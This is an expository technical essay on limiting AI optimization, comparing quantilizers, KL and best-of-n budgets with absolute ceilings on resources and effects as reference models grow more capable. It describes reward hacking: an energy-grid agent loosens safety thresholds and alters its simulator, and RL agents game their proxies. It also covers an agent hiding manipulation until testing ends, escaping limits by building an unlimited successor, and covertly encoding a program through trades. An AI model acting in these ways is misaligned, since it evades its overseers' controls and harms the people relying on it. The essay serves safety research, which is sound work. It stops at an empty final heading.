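# Capability-indexed optimization budgets versus absolute ceilings on resources and effects

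## Background: limits measured from a reference policy and limits fixed in advance

An AI agent usually works toward a score that only approximates what its designers want, and the harder it pursues the score, the more the difference can matter. Some proposals let the agent improve on behavior that people already trust, but limit how far it may depart from that behavior. Others set absolute caps on the tokens (word fragments) an agent may generate, the money it may spend, the computing power it may use, or the size of the change it may make in the world. The two approaches differ when AI systems improve, because a fixed limit on departures from trusted behavior can allow more harm once the system supplying that behavior becomes more capable.

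A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. The reference policy is the one from which the agent's departure is measured, and many papers call it the "base policy" or "base distribution". For a language model, it is often the model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that pushes a model toward higher reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward, the score it optimizes, might count outages and check whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. The true reward is what the utility company wants, including everything it never wrote down. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the sum of an explicit part that the agent can see and an implicit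 part that it can't. In one of Carey's examples, a pinball program traps the ball so that it bounces between two bumpers indefinitely. This raises the explicit score but lowers the implicit part, which penalizes the trick.

More proxy reward often brings more true reward at first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose and later fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which more proxy reward brings less true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that leaves a policy with less true reward than the reference policy, so reward hacking starts later than overoptimization. An overoptimized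 policy can therefore still earn more true reward than the reference policy.

### Budgets for departure

An optimization budget is the distance an agent may move from its reference policy in pursuit of reward. With a budget of zero, the agent behaves like the reference policy. Researchers measure this distance in several ways, which are not fully interchangeable even though they share units.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the simplest to picture. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from what is left, in proportion to the reference probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth. At q = 1 the agent imitates the reference, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a plain optimizer over everything the reference might conceivably do. A smaller q is thus a larger budget, and log(1/q) expresses it in nats, the units of the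 natural logarithm. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the reference and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The quantilizer discards most of the reference distribution and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions, so no action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was. The same factor limits expected cost. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Taylor's work, puts the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer at no more than 10 times that of its reference, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at no more than 100 times.

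A likelihood-ratio limit requires π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ β for every action a, where π is the agent's policy, π₀ the reference policy and β the permitted factor. A quantilizer satisfies this limit with β = 1/q, but the limit itself does not require ranking the actions.

The most common choice in language-model training is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)],

which averages the log-ratios, weighting each by how often the new policy takes the action. A KL budget caps this average. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, states it as a hard cap, though many training methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward instead. A penalty of that kind sets a price for departure and no fixed maximum, so a policy will depart further when there is more reward to gain.

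*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cap β on every ratio also caps the KL divergence, since an average of log-ratios cannot exceed log β. The converse fails because the average can be modest even when the ratio on one action is enormous.

What the budget covers also matters. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue for measuring KL divergence over a whole episode, as the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A hundredth of a nat per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, equivalent to a probability ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,026. Instead of the usual comparison of action probabilities, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares how often the trained and reference policies reach each combination of state and action. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large ratios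 more heavily than KL does. In its test environments, this approach achieved higher true reward than limits on action probabilities.

Best-of-n sampling reaches a similar result without any training: draw n answers from the reference, score them, and keep the best. The usual formula for its KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 the formula gives about 6 nats, and for n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, it gives about 10. They treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats, because the better answer's probability can only rise from one half to one. The formula,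 however, keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when each possible answer is so improbable that the n samples will hardly ever contain a repeat, which is roughly true of long texts. Mroueh showed that it is exact in an idealized case where rewards vary continuously and no two answers have the same reward.

### Two budgets of 10 nats

Suppose the reference policy would carry out a particular harmful plan once in a million attempts, and the proxy reward happens to rank this plan first. The agent then makes the plan as probable as the budget allows.

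Under a quantile budget of 10 nats, 1/q is about 22,026. The plan's probability can rise to 22,026 × 0.000001, or about 2%.

For a KL budget of 10 nats, merge everything except the harmful plan into a single alternative. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence (this is the data-processing inequality), so any policy within the budget must satisfy

P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − p)] ≤ 10,

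where p is one in a million and P is the plan's new probability. Solving this numerically gives P of about 0.76. At that point the plan is some 763,000 times as probable as before, a log-ratio of 13.5, and with a weight of 0.76 it contributes 10.3 nats. Everything else has become less probable and contributes −0.3. An agent can actually reach this figure by shrinking all its other actions in equal proportion. So the same nominal 10 nats allows the plan about 2% of the time in one case and about 76% in the other.

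Smaller KL budgets have the same weakness. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a policy that copies the reference except for a small fraction α of the time, when it takes one rare action. If the reference takes that action with probability p, the policy's divergence from the reference is roughly α log(α/p). Raising the action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore adds less than a tenth of a nat, whereas a quantile budget would have to be 9.2 nats to permit it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not very rare, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than the reference.

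The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, however, and one of their calculations shows the KL limit working well. They searched for nonsense strings that a reward model would score highly. The best one was so improbable under the reference model (a log-probability of about −1,340) that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats, for a tiny gain in reward. A KL budget therefore strongly limits behavior that is astronomically improbable under the reference model, but only weakly limits behavior that is merely rare. How well it guards against a harmful plan depends largely on which kind of behavior the plan involves, and a better reference model can change that.

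### What a better reference changes

Serious harm often takes skill. In Marklund and colleagues' energy grid example, an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, let alone one that brought down the grid. A reference policy with no competence gives almost no probability to any plan that works, including harmful ones. A more capable reference policy can write a harmful plan that works, and may sometimes do so.

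The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the point with a language model as the reference policy. Prompting the model for the plan of a good and extremely capable person improves its answers but also makes bad outcomes more likely. For example, the model might play a biologist whose excellent invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. The risk rises even with a single sample. Selecting the best of many samples raises it further, because selection favors simulated authors who are still more capable and less ordinary.

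How much the change matters depends on the kind of limit. The table gives the highest probability a harmful plan can have if the proxy ranks it first.

| Probability under the reference | Quantile budget of 10 nats | Best of 60,000 samples | KL budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 6% | 76% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22% | 45% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | over 99% | 100% |

The budgets are the same in every row. To hold the quantile figure at 2% while the plan's reference probability rises a hundredfold, the budget has to shrink from 10 nats to 5.4, or by 2.3 nats for every factor of ten. The probability need not rise, however. A better imitator of careful engineers may well cause fewer clumsy accidents, and an unchanged limit becomes safer for harms of that sort.

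On the other hand, a better reference needs less selection to do a given task. If the proxy can recognize success, a quantilizer needs a budget of about 6.9 nats to succeed reliably when the reference completes the task once in a thousand attempts, but only 2.3 nats when it completes the task once in ten. Gao and colleagues saw something like this when the larger of two policies gained less from optimization. A developer could therefore tighten the budget as the reference improves and still get the old tasks done, but people rarely buy a better model to do the old tasks.

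### Probability times size

Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times the size of the harm, summed over all such actions. Let p now be the total probability that the reference gives to harmful actions, and H the most harm that any of them can do. With a ratio limit of 1/q,

expected harm ≤ Hp/q.

If H is $1 billion, p is one in a million and the budget is 10 nats, the bound is about $22 million for each decision. If a better reference raises p tenfold, the bound rises to $220 million unless somebody lowers H or raises q. For a KL budget, p/q is replaced by the solution of the two-outcome inequality, which has no such simple formula. With the original p, the solution is 76%, so the bound is $760 million.

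The formula also shows when the two effects of a better reference cancel out. Let s be the reference's chance of completing the task. A quantilizer that sets q equal to s has a harm bound of Hp/s. If p and s rise by the same factor, the developer can shrink the budget accordingly without losing safety or usefulness. If p rises faster than s, because competent harm is becoming common faster than competent help, the harm bound rises even though the budget is shrinking.

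A relative budget limits only the probability, not H, and a more capable agent may well be able to do more damage in a single action. An absolute ceiling is a cap in fixed units that does not depend on a reference policy. A ceiling on effects limits H, but it needs an impact measure, a number for how much an agent changes the world compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. If such a ceiling kept the worst case on the grid to $10 million, the original $22 million bound would fall to $220,000. Ceilings on resources, such as tokens or compute, limit harm less directly, because how much harm an agent can do under the cap depends on how well it uses those resources.

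These factors correspond to three responses to a more capable reference:

- Shrink the optimization budget as a capability index rises. A capability index is a measured score of capability from which the developer sets the budget. This raises q to make up for a larger p.
- Measure departure from a deliberately weaker reference, such as an older or smaller model. This keeps p low and can leave q where it was.
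- Set absolute ceilings on resources and effects, which are meant to hold H down whatever happens to p.

When choosing among them, it helps to ask how much each limit reduces usefulness and what someone must be able to measure for the limit to hold.

The main limit on a relative budget's usefulness is that it restricts rare valuable behavior as much as rare harmful behavior. If a weak reference policy solves some engineering problem once in a million attempts, an agent with a quantile budget of 10 nats from that reference can solve it at most 2% of the time, even if a newer model would solve it every time. Under a KL budget of the same size the figure is 76%, so the KL budget's looseness makes it useful as well as dangerous. Ceilings have a similar problem, because a cap on the size of effects also rules out large good ones. Marklund and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this trade-off.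 In their model, an agent that pursues a fixed objective over outcomes becomes catastrophic when it is capable enough, but the right amount of constraint on its capabilities, which is hard to find, both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable results.

Measurement is even harder for relative budgets, because the bound depends on p, the probability of a harmful plan, which can't be read directly from a model. Showing by sampling alone, with 95% confidence, that p is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no harmful plans, and a judge able to recognize such plans. A capability index is easier to obtain, but it helps only to the extent that it tracks p. If the reference is a weaker model, the developer doesn't have to measure p again for each new model, but someone must have established that the weaker model was safe. For absolute ceilings, counting tokens is easy,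 but measuring impact in a way that captures the harms people care about is still a research problem.

Prinster and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a mismatch between what users want and what algorithms take as input. Users want to keep risk below some level, but they have to specify a maximum divergence or a penalty weight. Without a principled way to translate one into the other, they have to find the right setting by trial and error, and may discover that a setting is harmful only by trying it.

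## Quantilizers: tightening the quantile as the base becomes more capable

A quantilizer's budget is the easiest to shrink, because a single number, q, sets all of it. Jessica Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers takes only a line to prove. Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the proxy reward leaves out. Taking the limit on each action's probability, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

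E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q,

where E_Q and E_D are averages under the quantilizer and the reference policy, or base. Nobody has to know what c is. The bound holds for every cost function, even one that an adversary designed after reading the agent's code.

Taylor also proved that no other policy earns more proxy reward with the same protection. Suppose the inequality must hold for every possible cost function. For a cost function that is zero everywhere except on a single action a, the inequality reduces to P(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where P is the agent's policy. Since a can be any action, this cap applies to every action. The agent then earns the most proxy reward by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This covers exactly the top fraction q of the base, so the policy is a quantilizer.

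The proof relies on hidden costs never being negative and on each action having the same cost whichever policy chose it. The second condition fails if, for example, other traders work out what a trading agent is optimizing and start to exploit the agent.

Taylor reached the same design in another way in a 2016 post, *Another view of quantilizers*. Here the agent knows only that its proxy overestimates the true reward by at most k on average over the base's actions. An action that the base rarely takes can be greatly overrated without changing that average much, so maximizing the proxy is a poor strategy. If an adversary picks the true reward, the agent's best policy is a quantilizer, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive true reward. For a given q, the guaranteed true reward is the quantilizer's average proxy reward minus k/q.

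This gives a reason to raise q when the base changes. Suppose k is $1 and the average proxy reward is $10 at q = 1, $50 at q = 0.1 and $90 at q = 0.01. The guarantees are $9, $40 and −$10, so q = 0.1 is best. Now suppose a more capable base raises the averages to $20, $60 and $95, but also finds more ways to fool the proxy, so that k rises to $5. The guarantees become $15, $10 and −$405, so q = 1, which is plain imitation, is now best.

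### When unmodeled rewards can be positive

Hidden effects are sometimes good. Carey therefore extended the guarantee to an implicit reward that can be positive, as long as it never exceeds some cap M. If the base's average implicit reward is at least −k, then

E_Q[true reward] ≥ E_Q[proxy reward] − [k + (1 − q)M]/q.

The new term can be large. For example, a base might produce an unmodeled benefit of $1 million 99% of the time and an unmodeled loss of $99 million the other 1%. Its average implicit reward is zero, so k is zero and the base looks harmless. But if the proxy ranks the bad action first, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it every time and loses $99 million. MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A more capable base could well make the problem worse, because a good engineer often fixes faults that the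 score omits, and selecting for the score can lose that benefit.

Quantilizing is justified only if unmodeled benefits are capped. Carey proved that if benefits are unlimited but losses are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization, never from a quantilizer in between. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. For any other agent, an adversary can attach an enormous loss to an action that the agent takes more often than the base does, and balance it with an enormous benefit on an action that the agent takes less often. The base's average then stays the same while the agent's falls without limit.

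Carey's theorems also count against some common alternatives to quantilizers, which maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human behavior. When actions vary continuously, the base gives each exact action zero probability. An agent that always picks a single best action therefore makes that action infinitely more likely than the base does, and its loss can be arbitrarily large.

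Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using neural networks trained to copy the fraction q of human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. Carey compared these with a network that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that optimized the proxy.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
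|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish line quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance traveled | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The reinforcement learning agents gamed the proxy in all three environments. For example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, and the robot leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every environment, but imitation did better than the quantilizers in two of the three. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore true only for the reinforcement learning baselines.

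Only Video Pinball met the theorem's conditions, because its trapping penalty can never be positive, but quantilizing worked best in Hopper. Carey suggests that practice might depart from theory because the networks learn from a sample of the base's behavior and copy it imperfectly. A small q makes both problems worse. The top 1% of 380 pinball games, for example, leaves only about four games to train on.

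### A schedule for q

Suppose a developer will accept a harmful action in at most 1 decision out of 10,000. Since p, the base's total probability of harmful actions, can grow to at most p/q, the developer needs

q ≥ 10,000p.

The table applies this rule to four successive bases. The success rates are invented. Assuming the proxy can recognize success, a base success rate of s becomes s/q, up to a maximum of 100%.

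| Base's harm rate | Smallest permitted q | Old task: base → quantilizer | Hard task: base → quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% → 100% | 0.1% → 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 20% → 100% | 0.5% → 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 95% → 95% | 2% → 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | Not permitted | Not permitted |

On the old task, tightening barely lowers the success rate, because the base has become good enough to need little selection. On the hard task, the base's success rate rises 20-fold over the first three rows, while the quantilizer's falls to a fifth of what it was. Under this schedule the quantilizer's success rate on a hard task is s/(10,000p), so it improves only if the base's success rate, s, grows faster than its harm rate, p. If the developer had left q at 0.01, hard-task success would have risen to 50% and then 100%, but the limit on harm would also have risen, to 1 in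 1,000 and then 1 in 100.

In the last row, even pure imitation does ten times more harm than the developer will accept. No value of q can help, because q cannot exceed 1. The developer has to find another base or limit the damage in some other way.

The target also has to depend on how often the agent acts. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, an agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of doing something harmful at least once.

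The bound p/q is the harm rate in the worst case, where the proxy ranks harmful actions above all others. If the proxy had no tendency to favor harm, the quantilizer's harm rate would stay at p for any q. The schedule gives up usefulness to guard against a bad proxy, so a developer with good evidence that the proxy doesn't favor harm could use a smaller q.

If the developer estimates p from a capability index, the limit on harm will be off by the same factor as the estimate. Two models could have the same score on software tasks and very different harm rates, perhaps because only one developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Suppose the harm rates are 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. Calibrating the index on the safer model would give q = 0.01 for both, and the other model could then do harm in up to 1 out of 100 decisions.

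Extrapolating from older models is risky too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. This is hard to observe at low levels of optimization because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. Adversaries can also arise from the system's own optimization, but only once it is powerful enough. A trend in harm rates among weak models might therefore miss the harms that matter most. Calibrating the limit on observed harm, as conformal policy control does, at least avoids having to infer harm from capability.

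### When a small q selects only bad actions

A quantilizer can become dangerous abruptly as q shrinks. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is an exploit with the highest proxy scores, 1 in 20 is a good solution that scores slightly lower, and the rest are mediocre. At q = 0.5, the agent is safe but not very useful: 0.2% of its choices are exploits, 10% are good solutions, and nearly all the rest are mediocre. At q = 0.05, 98% of its choices are good and 2% are exploits, but at q = 0.001 all of them are exploits.

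A better base moves these thresholds. If exploits rise to 1 action in 100 and good solutions to 1 in 5, a quantilizer that still uses q = 0.05 chooses an exploit 20% of the time. At q = 0.2, it chooses an exploit 5% of the time and a good solution the other 95%. The best q is now about four times what it was, and even at that setting the agent does more harm than it used to.

One might instead accept any action whose proxy score is within a few percent of the maximum. That removes the mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only exploits are left. If every high-scoring action does serious hidden harm, no selection rule can find one that scores well without it.

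It can help to cap the score and make sure there is an ordinary way to reach the cap. For example, an agent might get full marks for producing one paperclip, with steel wire and suitable tools already on the bench. Many harmless plans then get the top score, and an exploit can't score higher. This works only for tasks that people understand well enough to know that a safe solution exists.

### Language models as the base

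*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn concludes that little is gained by quantilizing the obvious candidate, a language model prompted to write as a good person would. An agent that acts on a single sample is about as safe and as capable as a person. Selecting among many samples makes its plans stronger only by making them less normal, and their normality was the reason to trust them. The search might also turn up text in the voice of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human.

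Jermyn also thinks the method is inefficient. Finding an action in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and yields log₂(1/q) bits of selection. A hundred samples yield 6.6 bits, and 20 bits take about a million samples. Jermyn expects that using the same computing power to train a larger model for longer would usually do more for capability. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

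One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not to make generative models safer, and that they are for cases where the training distribution really is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than the possibility that the distribution was unsafe to begin with. A developer could save compute by training a second model on the filtered outputs instead of repeating the search. The commenter seems right about the main risk, and the point fits the schedule above, in which everything depends on p.

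Carey's theorem allows a single action to have an arbitrarily large hidden cost as long as the base's average cost stays within k, but it requires an upper limit on hidden benefits. This answers another commenter's objection that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. The objection still matters in practice, because an enormous cost on a very rare action can make k large without anyone noticing.

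A third proposal in the comments was to train the model on its own best outputs, so that its "pretty good" biology gradually improves and the agent never needs an extraordinary biologist. The reply was that gradual changes could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous misaligned model. Each round of training also creates a new base, with its own harm rate to measure.

Prompts complicate the accounting further. Ryan Carey, in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), observed that a language model can itself be treated as a quantilizer of human text, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. This follows from the definition of conditional probability:

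P(text given prompt) ≤ P(text)/P(prompt).

If the prompt has a one-in-a-billion probability in ordinary human writing, the model may produce a dangerous continuation a billion times as often as the prompt and that continuation appear together in such writing. The guarantee relative to human text is then almost useless. A developer can avoid this only by treating the prompted model as the base and measuring its harm rate, and must repeat the measurement whenever the prompt changes significantly.

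### How much can a few bits do?

A more radical objection to quantilizers is that a quantilizer earns roughly the same proxy reward as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose a short program can reproduce a numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base. A strategy in the top fraction q will probably appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, and its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down. An optimizer allowed that many bits, plus a fixed allowance for the program, can therefore do at least as well as a typical choice by the quantilizer.

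The converse requires a base that favors short descriptions. The best strategy describable in n bits then has a base probability of 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability must therefore choose that strategy or one that scores at least as well.

The equivalence matters because people had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output, and many found the idea unsatisfactory. A budget of 10 nats is 14.4 bits, less than two characters of ordinary computer text, but a single bit is enough to launch a missile if the output is already connected to the launch system.

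Yet equal proxy reward doesn't mean equal safety. An optimizer choosing among short computer programs may pick one that a human would practically never write, whereas a quantilizer with a human base picks any given program at most 1/q times as often as a human would. The harm that a few bits of selection can do also depends on the options available. Picking the best of about 100 plans takes 6.6 bits whether the base is a weak model producing clumsy plans or a strong model producing expert ones, so counting bits doesn't solve the original problem.

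### Many decisions and new agents

So far the agent has made one decision. MIRI also acknowledged, in its announcement of Taylor's paper, that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, a whole sequence can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as probable as under the base distribution. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, that is more than a million times. To limit the ratio to 100 over 20 steps, the agent would need a q of about 0.79 at each step, which is close to imitating the base distribution.

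In one example, a trading agent buys or sells one share each minute, and its base decides by tossing a coin. Unknown to the agent's designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. No single trade is more than twice as probable as it was under the base, yet the agent could choose its trades to write any million-bit program, including a dangerous AI. Coin tosses would produce that program with a probability of 2^(−1,000,000).

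The danger comes from costs that depend on a combination of actions. If the total cost is the sum of each decision's cost, and the decisions don't affect one another, quantilizing each decision multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q. Quantilizing the whole sequence as a single action gives the same bound without those assumptions, but the agent then has to search over entire sequences.

A middle course is to model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If hidden penalties belong to states, the agent can maximize its average reward minus a penalty based on how often it visits each state relative to the base. This penalty is proportional to the largest ratio, across all states, of the agent's visit frequency to the base's. If the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, it can find an optimal policy in polynomial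 time. That policy depends only on the current state, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. The protection holds only if the states include everything relevant to harm, such as the other computer's file in the trading example.

An agent can also escape its limit by building another agent. The definition of a quantilizer gives it no reason to build successors that quantilize, or to keep quantilizing if it can rewrite itself. A maximizer would earn more proxy reward, so a plan to build one may rank near the top. MIRI answers that building a maximizer may be a bizarre action under the base, in which case a quantilizer will rarely do it. If the base delegates to a maximizer with probability d, the quantilizer does so with probability at most d/q.

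That is reassuring if the base is a person answering letters, but less so if it is a capable programming system that routinely delegates work to optimization software it writes and runs. One such delegation may be enough to cause harm, because the resulting maximizer has no quantile limit. When setting a schedule, the developer should therefore include unsafe delegation among the harmful actions counted in p. This could force q up quickly as the base learns to build agents.

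### Limiting capability when the objective is fixed

A quantilizer is designed to work with a flawed proxy. Marklund and colleagues argue mathematically that writing a better proxy instead may require an impractical amount of information. Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them, and the designer sets it before the agent learns about the environment.

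In the energy grid example, most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and passes its simulation tests by altering the simulator. A designer who foresaw either trick could forbid it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best average true reward a policy can get if it is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. On the grid, this corresponds roughly to carrying on without the agent's help. The "primordial value" is the best that a capable agent achieves on average by optimizing a reward function unrelated to what people want. They assume that it is much lower than the contemporary value, since a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal would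 probably rearrange the world into something useless. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two values.

Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/α) × KL(V† ‖ ε).

Here α is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and ε. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are desirable.

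The KL term grows with the number of bits needed to specify a safe outcome. That outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives, and the factor 1/α is roughly the length of that list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

The strength of this conclusion depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If V† = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and α is one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. The bound reaches millions of terabytes only if ε is almost unimaginably small. It could be that small if outcomes include every conceivable sequence of future observations, since most of these would be gibberish. But a few bits can be enough to pick out a safe outcome even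 when a full description of it would be enormous.

The independence assumption matters at least as much, because it rules out learning from similar cases. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound keeps its form, but α is now the chance of reaching a group. Grouping doesn't raise α if the environment is deterministic and either all or none of the outcomes in each group are attainable. Human preferences have more structure, since someone who knows that blackouts are bad in one city can infer that they are bad in another. Marklund and colleagues leave richer kinds of generalization to future work.

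Their result about the right amount of limitation, which they call Goldilocks' Law, uses a KL penalty. The agent chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies and λ sets the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent simply follows P₀. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give more true reward on average than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how well they would actually do.

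The proof builds a proxy from a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus unrelated noise. As λ rises from zero, average true reward at first increases at a rate proportional to the variance in true reward among the policies in P₀. This happens because even a very noisy proxy slightly favors the better policies.

The theorem proves that a useful setting exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The gain could be tiny, and there might be none if the proxy's errors favor harmful policies. The starting point also matters, because P₀ contains no information about the environment and is therefore useless but benign, whereas a capable base has already learned a great deal. The slope calculation still applies to other fixed starting distributions, so a small departure from one can improve on its average, but a developer can't use the calculation to determine how large a departure is safe or how q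 should change from one model to the next.

Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the objective to reduce risk while giving up less capability. The designer could correct the agent as it works, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their lower bound on information covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out this approach, but they leave open when updating would prevent a catastrophe.

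## Reward-model experiments: does a stronger policy need a smaller KL budget?

A developer who ties a KL budget to a capability index assumes that a more capable policy goes wrong at a smaller distance from its reference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, start from a similar premise, that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They argue that this happens because a score captures only part of what people want, so very different behaviors can earn the same score, and a strong optimizer finds the ones that are easiest to produce.

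Experiments can test part of this by optimizing a weaker and a stronger policy against the same proxy reward. The stronger policy's true reward should peak at a lower KL divergence.

### Finding the best budget

Gao and colleagues ran this test in 2022, on models that are small by current standards. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Scoring answers with the gold model took few resources, so Gao and colleagues could keep optimizing long after the true reward had started to fall.

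Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and R the gain in gold reward. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how quickly optimization helps at first, and β is how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

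The best budget is where the slope reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

best KL budget = (α/2β)², and peak gain = α²/4β.

Overoptimization begins at the best budget. The gold reward falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times the best budget in nats. Beyond that point the policy does worse than the reference, which is what reward hacking means here. The table uses invented coefficients to show what changes the best budget.

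| Case | α | β | Best budget | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.20 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 |
| Slower erosion | 1.0 | 0.16 | 9.8 nats | 1.56 |
| Slower initial gains | 0.8 | 0.20 | 4.0 nats | 0.80 |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.25 nats | 1.00 |

The budget depends only on the ratio of α to β, which varied with the reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, they could keep α fixed and explain the whole effect of a larger proxy by a smaller β. Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although the pattern was less regular.

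The best KL budget for reinforcement learning is e^(2(α/β − 1)) nats, which is very sensitive to β. If α/β is actually 2, a developer who underestimates β by 20% would get a ratio of 2.5 and could set the budget at 20 nats instead of 7.4.

Retraining the reward model during optimization also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected effect of splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds and training a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward rises by βd log k. Under those assumptions the best total budget grows by a factor of k², so two rounds allow four times as many nats as one. They expected this result to fail when the rounds become very short. Retraining the reward model is different from resetting the reference policy, which changes the point from which KL is measured.

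### Two policy sizes, one peak

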